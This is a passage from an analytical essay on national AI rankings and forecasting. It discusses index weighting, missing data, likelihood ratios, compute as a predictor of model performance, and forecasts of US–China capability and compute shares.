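| Country B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Country C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

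Changing the weights can reverse a national AI ranking even when the countries have not changed. Country A ranks first and Country B last when patents carry 60 percent of the weight, but the order reverses when chips carry 60 percent.

With equal weights, all three countries tie. A sum treats indicators as substitutes, so Country A's 0.4 lead over Country C in patents makes up for its 0.4 deficit in chips. The geometric mean, here the square root of patents × chips, puts Country C ahead with 0.60 against 0.45. Country A would need a patent score of 1.8 to match Country C, but the maximum is 1.

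The geometric mean is more accurate than a sum for measuring a country's ability to train frontier models, because patents can't replace chips. It would still be wrong if Country A could rent chips abroad. A sum may be reasonable for measuring the total amount of AI activity. The geometric mean also works badly with Stanford's rescaling, which gives the lowest country on any indicator a 0, because one zero makes the whole product zero.

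*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks countries' preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI, cites Andrea Saltelli's warning that untested composite indicators can be "constructed to tell any story". In its own tests, shifting weights by 5 percentage points barely changed the order (the rank correlation stayed above 0.99). A more extreme change moved ten jurisdictions into a different tier, even though the rank correlation was still 0.957. A high correlation for the whole list can therefore hide a change in an individual country's tier.

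*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), whose pillars have weights of 60, 10 and 30 percent, reports that using equal weights or a geometric mean instead mainly affects mid-level ranks. Countries in the middle change rank more easily because their scores are closer together. In Stanford's 2023 scores, the United States led China by 30 points, while only 9 points separated Britain in third place from Singapore in tenth.

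Even the United States' rank can change a lot with the weights. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) is an opinion piece that scores 24 economies partly by judgement. It ranks the United States tenth when all six categories count equally, third with extra weight on AI and computing, and eleventh with extra weight on physical infrastructure. The country also ranks tenth when the index uses a geometric mean.

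If one country scores higher than another on every indicator, no choice of weights can reverse their order. The United States doesn't lead China on every indicator, since China published more AI papers and received more AI patents in 2023. A user of Stanford's ranking who put all the weight on patents would see China overtake the United States.

### Double counting

Two indicators that rise and fall together act like one indicator with their combined weight. Stanford's ranking includes AI papers and their citations, the number of supercomputers and their combined speed, and social media posts about AI and each country's share of the discussion. Papers and citations together have more than three times the weight of notable models.

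Some overlap between indicators is useful, since citations give some indication of quality that a count of papers doesn't. But few readers notice the combined weight of overlapping indicators. Fattorini and colleagues gave responsible-AI research a low weight because the same work may also count under research and development. Fierce Network credits data centres under computing, and credits them again under deployment only if there is separate evidence that industry uses AI.

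### Totals and figures per person

Stanford also publishes a ranking adjusted for population. In 2023 Luxembourg led it with 46.84, ahead of Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29.

National totals should be used to compare countries' capacity to train frontier models, because a training run needs as many chips in a small country as in a large one. Per-capita figures better show how easily a typical firm or researcher can get computing time, but they are unstable for small countries, where one company or university can change the result.

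Stanford's main ranking combines total investment and total patents with rates such as the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills. Including rates helps explain why Luxembourg scored 26.25 on economic competitiveness, just behind China's 27.09.

### Missing Chinese data

In 2023, Stanford had figures for 35 of the 42 indicators for China and 41 for the United States. China's missing indicators probably include those from LinkedIn, which has closed its Chinese service. If all the LinkedIn indicators are missing, about a tenth of China's score, by weight, is based on the medians of other countries. The index doesn't show whether this raises or lowers China's score.

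Missing supercomputer data is a worse problem because the gap isn't visible. Stanford takes its data from Top500, a public list of the fastest machines. China stopped reporting to that list in 2023, according to *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025). China's total is now too low because unreported machines aren't counted, but Stanford doesn't replace it with a median because the total isn't blank.

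Investment figures also miss much of China's spending. Stanford counts private money, while Haag cites research finding that Chinese local governments' venture funds put roughly $184 billion into AI-related firms over a decade. But Chinese media reported in March 2025 that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing resources were idle, so counting hardware would overstate how much computing power China was using.

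### Ranking the EU beside its members

Fierce Network used to rank the European Union alongside its members Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Finland, which counted the same factories and data centres twice. In 2026 it removed the EU from the ranking and now shows it separately for comparison. The United States rose three places that year. If the EU had previously ranked above the United States, removing the EU accounts for one of those places.

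Including the EU can also change other countries' scores. Suppose the United States has 50 units of something, Germany 40 and the lowest country none. Germany scores 80. If the EU joins the list with 100 units, Germany's score drops to 40.

The EU still belongs in some comparisons because it writes AI law for all its members. Prabhakar and colleagues include it as a "supranational comparator" in their study of AI policy. They also keep computing power, economic conditions and talent separate instead of merging them into a second index. An analyst can rank either the EU as a whole or its members, but not both in one list.

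### The case for indexes

The best indexes are transparent about their weights. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), research director Vanessa Parli presents adjustable weights as the tool's distinguishing feature. A reader who thinks internet speed is irrelevant can set its weight to zero and see how the ranking changes. An expert who declares that one country is ahead also weighs the evidence, but readers can't inspect those weights.

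Indexes also cover many countries that benchmarks leave out. The latest Oxford Insights edition includes 195 countries, only a handful of which have a model worth entering in a frontier benchmark. For most governments the useful comparison is with their neighbours, and an index may be the only place where someone has collected the data for it.

National AI rankings are most useful for finding weak points. A country that ranks tenth overall but thirtieth for talent can act on the talent ranking without needing the overall score. It should compare its score with other countries' scores on the same pillar, because scores on different pillars may not be comparable. WITSA (2026), a technology industry association, found that AI company formation was the weakest pillar in its index, averaging 30.6 against 62.8 for data. If the index rescales scores against the leader, as Stanford does, the low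 average could just mean that one country is far ahead of the rest.

### Haag's single measures

Haag, an economist at the Federal Reserve, argues that the choice of indicators, weights and aggregation method can hide important measures and penalize unusual national strategies. In the four indexes he compares, China ranked second on Stanford's, 11th on WIPO's Global Innovation Index, 23rd on Oxford Insights' 2024 index and 30th on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. India ranged from fourth on Stanford's to 71st on the IMF's.

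He therefore compares countries on one measure at a time.

| | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of known AI supercomputer capacity | 74% | 4.8% | 14% |
| Data centres, 2024 | 4,049 | About 2,250 | 379 |
| Electricity generating capacity | 1,293 GW | 1,125 GW | About 3,200 GW |

Reporting each measure separately is more informative than a rank, because it shows that China is far behind in data centres and far ahead in electricity, which an average would hide.

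Separate measures have their own problems, however. In the first row, China has about a fifth of the American computing capacity but less than a tenth as many data centres. These ratios differ because the data centre count ignores size. An appendix to the note lists 5,381 American data centres instead of 4,049. Estimates of AI use vary even more. American adoption is 9.4 percent in official business statistics and 53 percent in an international survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG.

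Haag also has to choose which measures to show, so his conclusion that the United States largely outperforms other advanced economies depends on his judgement of which ones matter. Readers can, however, see the evidence and disagree.

### GAO's four steps

GAO doesn't reject rankings, but it asks analysts to start by choosing an outcome that policymakers care about, such as higher productivity or better public services. They then pick the drivers and signals relevant to that outcome, analyse the data, and develop policy options. GAO also tells them to consider unwanted results of promoting AI, such as higher electricity demand and lost jobs.

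In GAO's worked example, policymakers want to help their country's companies export AI. The analysts decide to rank nations by their ability to influence global AI standards and choose indicators of that ability.

The procedure doesn't produce the weights, so two analysts who agree on the outcome can still disagree about how much each indicator matters. But they can now argue about each weight in terms of that outcome. For example, internet speed makes up 5 percent of Stanford's 2023 score, and an analyst studying influence over technical standards would struggle to justify counting it at all.

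## How forecasters can combine the measures

Forecasters can usually make better use of chips, patents and test scores by asking one question with a specific date than by merging the measures into one number. They can then adjust their probability for each relevant measure according to how strongly it bears on the answer. The main example below is whether the best Chinese model will be within three months of the best American model at the end of 2027.

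### Fixing the question

A forecast needs a date and a source that will settle it. One good example is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024), which asked whether a Chinese organization would reach the top three of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. An organization counted as Chinese if it had its headquarters in mainland China, did most of its language-model work there, or was at least half owned or controlled from there. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) specified which column of the ranking to read, when to read it (about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 14 November 2025) and how to handle ties.

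"Within three months" is also ambiguous, because the gap depends on when it is measured. If a Chinese model released in June matches the best American model of May, it is one month behind at release. If American models then improve over the summer and no better Chinese model follows, China is much further behind by December. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by answering yes if China's best score on 31 December 2027 is at least as high as America's best score on 30 September 2027.

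Forecasters could settle this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best American score would be about 180 a year later, so a Chinese model would need about 180 by the end of 2027. The terms should use the central estimates, because three months of progress adds only 3.5 points and the uncertainty ranges are wider than that. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, a range of 141.0 to 147.2. Reading the scores in March 2028 would leave time to test models released in late December.

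The choice of source also affects the forecast's starting probability. On the ECI, China's lag never fell below four months between 2023 and early 2026. But by Stanford's measure, DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). A forecaster who expects the question to be resolved by a preference ranking should therefore start with a higher probability of China matching the US than one who expects it to be resolved by the ECI.

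### From chip orders to use

Most of the measures track a step between a company ordering chips and people using a model. Forecasters can use the delays between these steps to judge which figures can still affect the answer to their question.

| Step | Where it shows up | Rough delay before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Chip order | Company announcements, suppliers' order books | Half a year |
| Import or delivery | Customs records, chip sales | Three to six months |
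| Installed compute | Estimates of data centres and their owners | Two to nine months of training |
| Trained model | Little public evidence | Perhaps two months of testing |
| Release | Benchmarks, Chinese filings | Days to years |
| Use | Surveys, usage records, government contracts | |

The half-year estimate for an order comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. It applies to purchases of $30 million to $1 billion and assumes that the buyer has somewhere to put the chips. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. Satellite images can give some warning, since Epoch AI normally assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

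Installing delivered chips takes perhaps three to six months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for some delay between Nvidia's recorded sales and the date when OpenAI can use the chips.

Training time varies a lot. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 in 55 days. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about 8.6 months are inefficient, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. This estimate has a wide margin of error, from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

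Relevant evidence can appear many months before a model's release. Suppose a developer releases a model on 31 December 2027 after three to six months of installing chips, a training run of three to six months, and two months of testing. The chips must have arrived between late October 2026 and late April 2027, and the developer must have ordered them between April and October 2026. Customs figures for the winter of 2026–27 are therefore useful for forecasting which models will be released by the end of 2027, while figures for late 2027 mostly cover chips that arrive too late.

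The estimate is crude, but it is consistent with a blogger's guess about older models. In *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, Alderson suggests that developers probably trained Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, both from late 2025, on chips installed by the end of 2024. A developer can also avoid the wait by renting chips that are already running, though the American rule of November 2026 makes this harder for Chinese firms.

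Adoption, the last step, differs most between countries. The Next Web (2026) reports that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years of its launch, but adoption is 61 percent in Singapore and 28.3 percent in the United States, which ranks 24th. A country's lead in releasing models is therefore weak evidence that it also leads in using them.

Several measures don't help answer the 2027 question, and including them for completeness only adds noise. Most patents published in 2027 will describe inventions from 2025 and 2026, and few will concern how to train a frontier model. The trade-based complexity index ends in 2023. Government tenders mainly show what officials want to buy.

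### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a piece of evidence favours one answer:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the evidence if the answer is yes ÷ chance of seeing it if the answer is no

Evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless, because it is equally likely either way. To update a forecast, multiply the odds by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster starts at 20 percent, which is odds of 0.25 (one to four). All the numbers in this illustration are invented.

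| Evidence | Chance if yes | Chance if no | Ratio | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More Chinese filings | 84% | 80% | 1.05 | 21% |
| China's share of compute falls | 48% | 80% | 0.6 | 14% |
| The lag has recently shrunk | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 19% |

The combined odds are 0.25 × 1.05 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.236, a probability of about 19 percent. The forecast barely changes because the falling share and the shrinking lag nearly cancel out.

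The enormous growth in filings is very weak evidence that China's best laboratory is catching up, because filings for products such as parcel-company chatbots would continue either way. The size of a change in a measure is therefore a poor guide to its likelihood ratio.

The same table gives the ratio for the opposite evidence. If a shrinking lag has a 45 percent chance in one case and a 30 percent chance in the other, a lag that doesn't shrink has a 55 percent chance in the first and a 70 percent chance in the second. Dividing 55 by 70 gives a ratio of 0.79, which lowers the forecast to 11 percent instead of raising it to 19 percent.

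The evidence on the lag changed during 2026. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had been only four months behind on average since January. But the estimates available in December point to a Chinese lag of six to nine months. On cyber tasks, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, from China's Z.ai, six to seven months behind in October. A forecaster writing in December 2026 should probably use 0.79 rather than 1.5.

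The ratios are judgements, and forecasters will choose different ones. Writing them down at least shows where the forecasters disagree. If one assigns the compute share a ratio of 0.3 and another assigns it 0.9, they can discuss how much compute matters instead of only comparing their final probabilities.

A starting forecast also mustn't use evidence that appears again in the table. Someone who reached 20 percent by looking at the lags up to mid-2026 should update only on what has happened since.

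### Evidence with a common source

Forecasters can safely multiply ratios only if each one accounts for the evidence already used. Suppose a forecaster whose estimate is 20 percent reads that China's compute share has fallen and applies the ratio of 0.6, which lowers the estimate to 13 percent. A second article reports the same fall, using the same customs records. Applying 0.6 again would lower the estimate to 8 percent, but the second article adds no new evidence, so its ratio should be 1.

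Usually the overlap is partial. If two measures are equally noisy, the variance of their average (the typical squared error) is

variance of the average = variance of one measure × (1 + *r*) ÷ 2

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Averaging two measures with unrelated errors halves the variance. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only 10 percent, and the typical error by about 5 percent. Adding more measures of the same kind hardly helps. Ten of them would cut the variance by 18 percent, and no number of them could cut it by more than 20.

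The correlation in the formula is between the measures' errors, not between the measures. Two accurate measures of the same thing should agree. Their agreement is a problem only if they would also be wrong together, as two estimates of smuggled chips could be if both relied on the same press reports.

Agreement between two measures confirms little when both are calculated from the same data. Moon and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 across 162 economies between their index of current specialization in AI goods and their index of potential for expansion. But they calculate both indices from the same export data and complexity weights, and they warn that the correlation is not independent validation.

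Forecasters cannot calculate the correlation between the measures' errors until they know the true values, which they may never know for national AI capability. They can instead trace each figure back to its raw source and allow one likelihood ratio per source.

### Treating capability as unseen

A latent-variable model assumes that the quantity of interest can't be observed and that each measure reflects it imperfectly. In its simplest form:

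measure = usual level + loading × capability + error

The loading shows how strongly a measure reflects capability. The model estimates the loadings from how the measures move together, whereas the publisher of a composite index chooses the weights.

Suppose an analyst has three measures for many countries, all on a common scale, and their errors are unrelated. The correlation between any two then equals the product of their loadings. In an invented example, chips and benchmark scores correlate at 0.72, chips and patents at 0.27, and benchmark scores and patents at 0.24. So

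(loading of chips)² = 0.72 × 0.27 ÷ 0.24 = 0.81

and the loading of chips is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for benchmark scores and 0.3 for patents. The model would therefore rely mostly on chips and benchmark scores and give patents little weight.

This approach works well for comparing AI models, because many models take the same tests. It is much harder to apply to countries, because few have a developer near the frontier. With data from only ten countries, a correlation of 0.27 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.43 to 0.77. If the sample correlation were 0.10 instead, the loading of chips would drop from 0.9 to 0.55. If it were 0.40, the squared loading would be 1.2, which is impossible for measures on this scale. With data from only the United States and China, any two measures on which the countries differ would correlate at exactly 1 or −1.

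Using several years of data doesn't fully solve this, because ten years of figures for China still describe one country, often with the same bias every year.

Definitions also change. If a latent-variable model treated the old and new versions of Artificial Analysis's index as one series, it would show a sudden fall in China's relative ability in October 2026, although only the test had changed. The analyst can estimate separate loadings for each version, but this requires AI models with scores on both and adds more quantities to estimate from the same few countries.

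The main problem with latent-variable models is that they estimate whatever the measures have in common. National totals of chips, patents, papers and companies all rise with the size of the economy, so the estimated "capability" may be little more than GDP. For now, these models are useful for combining benchmarks, but not for producing one number per country.

### How well compute predicts performance

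The ratio of 0.6 for a falling compute share assumes that compute affects who has the best model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while allowing for release period and developer.

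Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that would have scored 50 percent would score about 69 percent.

The share of performance that compute explains depends on which models are compared. Compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to it at the frontier. The best models' compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, which outweighed the differences in efficiency between developers.

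Even after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A single Chinese model can therefore beat an American model trained on ten times the compute, but that result would not show that China has found a lasting substitute for chips.

The frontier result is less secure than it looks. It comes from comparing Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 using the average effect of compute across the whole sample. Among the larger models of major developers, the effect was only about three-fifths as strong. At that rate, extra compute would explain roughly 70 percent of the improvement between the two models instead of all of it. The compute figures for some closed models are also estimates by outsiders. The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now dominate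 the frontier. Mertens and colleagues report that adding ten of them makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, though scale remains the main factor.

#### DeepSeek in early 2025

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released on 20 January 2025, is the best-known case in which training compute seemed to be a poor measure of capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a speculative figure ten times as high for OpenAI's o1. Yet o1 scored higher on only six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek published scores for both models, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*.

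Grok 3, which xAI announced a month after R1, used nearly 90 times as much training compute but scored slightly lower on the ECI (138.7, against R1's 139.3).

Forecasters were mostly surprised. The 88 people who answered RAND's question gave a Chinese model a 30 percent chance of reaching the top three, and R1 did so three days after its release. (One such result doesn't show that 30 percent was a bad forecast, since events with that probability should happen about three times in ten.)

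R1's success had ordinary causes. Its base model, V3, matched Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* describes this as a normal result of improving methods. Reasoning was also new, and it improved efficiency more than most innovations do. Epoch AI still judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency.

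The advantage didn't last, either. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the ECI, while GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. R1 is good evidence that compute can't predict which of two models released in the same month will score higher, but it is only weak evidence against using compute to predict which country will lead over several years.

#### Making up for less compute

A laboratory with less compute can invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods, or train on their models' outputs. Epoch AI examined all three in April 2026. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and pay higher salaries, so they probably invent at least as fast. Copying takes time, and laboratories with more compute can copy too. Training on rivals' outputs helps most, perhaps reducing the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

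Epoch AI therefore doubted that the gap between the countries would narrow much within two to three years. It acknowledged that the evidence was limited and that a breakthrough could change the outcome. It also noted that leading laboratories may use their own models to speed up research, which would widen the gap even if compute shares stayed the same.

Forecasters shouldn't use forecasts of compute as forecasts of capability. In Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), the median forecast among 14 forecasters was that a Chinese developer would reach that amount of training compute 11.6 months after a Western one. That is longer than the average capability lag of seven months, as one would expect if Chinese laboratories make up part of the difference by using compute more efficiently.

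### Averaging forecasts

A forecaster can also use other people's forecasts. Averaging them is often sensible if they answer the same question in the same unit.

If forecasts' errors are unrelated, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each forecast's errors, so better forecasts get more weight. But in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than 50 years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) found that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equally weighted average came third for yearly data.

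This is partly because the best weights gain little when the forecasts are about equally good. This table shows the error variance for two forecasts with unrelated errors.

| Typical errors | Better forecast alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 and 3.0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.90 |

In the first row, perfect weights reduce the variance by only 3 percent relative to equal weights. A forecaster has to estimate those weights from past results, and errors in the estimates can easily add more variance than that. Smith and Wallis give this explanation, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017). *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that weights fitted to the past can fail when the process itself changes. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that noise in the underlying forecasts can hide even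 large differences due to the weights.

Equal weights are the sensible default for national AI forecasts. These forecasts have only a few yearly results, which are far too few for estimating weights, and within months export rules or new training methods can change the process being forecast.

The second row shows the exception, where one forecast is so much worse than the other that including it at equal weight is worse than ignoring it. A forecaster should remove clearly poor forecasts before averaging, or use the median if a few are extreme. Averaging also helps little when all the forecasters rely on the same information, because they then err in the same direction.

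### A published forecast of compute shares

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, shows how much a forecast depends on its assumptions. It projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031.

| Region | Share in 2031 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| China | About 15% | Forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
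| Europe | Slightly above 5% | A list of existing and announced data centres |
| Rest of the world | About 11% | Announced projects and judgement |
| United States | A bit less than 70% | What remains |

The American share is a remainder, so every error in the other rows changes it. If China reached only 10 percent, the forecast would give the United States about 74 percent.

China's share depends on the unit. It is currently 11.5 percent in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100e, because China's chips do less work for the same electricity. Europe 2031 explains this and uses gigawatts because they suit energy policy and the comparison between Europe and the United States. For a question about computing power, the projected 15 percent needs to be converted to H100e, which gives about 7 percent if the difference in efficiency stays the same.

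Even the 7 percent forecast for China is an increase, and the forecast includes little argument for it. The figure may be too high if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

The European figure assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. The large projects listed for the rest of the world add up to almost 24 gigawatts, but 11 percent of the total would be about 41 gigawatts, so smaller or unannounced projects would have to supply the other 17.

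The forecast assumes that bottlenecks in chipmaking will slow growth from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031. Epoch AI's October data support a slowdown, since growth in the computing power sold each quarter has fallen from its 2023 surge to about 2.5 times a year. That figure measures computing power rather than gigawatts, so it can't confirm the exact rate. The current rate of 2.2 also fits poorly with the forecast's 5 percent share for Europe. If the world's 30 gigawatts grew 2.2 times during 2026, the total would reach 66, and Europe's expected 2 gigawatts would be 3 percent of that.

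The forecast is still useful, partly because its assumptions are clear enough for readers to test. Its ranking is also much more reliable than its percentages, because the United States would still be far ahead if China's share doubled.

### When a measure becomes a target

A measure loses value once people have a reason to raise it for its own sake. China's patent subsidies and Beijing's pride in its number of filed models are both examples. Suppose a model near the frontier has a 60 percent chance of getting a high benchmark score, and a weaker model has a 20 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is 3. If developers learn to train for the test and the weaker model's chance rises to 50 percent, the ratio falls to 1.2, which makes the same high score almost worthless as evidence.

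Selective publication weakens a score in the same way. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but ranked below it on Artificial Analysis's independent index.

Once China stops reporting its supercomputers or its army takes tenders offline, a lower count can mean either weaker capability or more secrecy. Forecasters should stop using the trend after the date when reporting changed.

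Measures that are hard to fake are more reliable. A government can pay for thousands of weak patents, but it can't easily fake a data centre's electricity use or a good score on questions the developer has never seen. Even these measures need checking, since a data centre can be full of idle chips. A forecaster should therefore decide in advance which evidence would count as a check on the main measure and which would change the forecast.

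### Measures for the three questions

| Question | Main measure | Check | Observation that should change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will have the best model? | Capability lag on independent tests with private questions | Compute that each leading developer can use for one training run | Two successive Chinese releases within three months of the American frontier on those tests |
| Who will have the most computing power? | Installed H100e, counted by location, ownership or access as the question specifies | Customs records, chip output and data centres' electricity supply | A change in export rules, or Chinese chip output several times higher than expected |
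| Who will use AI most widely? | Surveys that ask the same question in each country | Usage records from companies that host models, including open-weight ones | Usage rising much faster in one country for several quarters, with surveys moving the same way |
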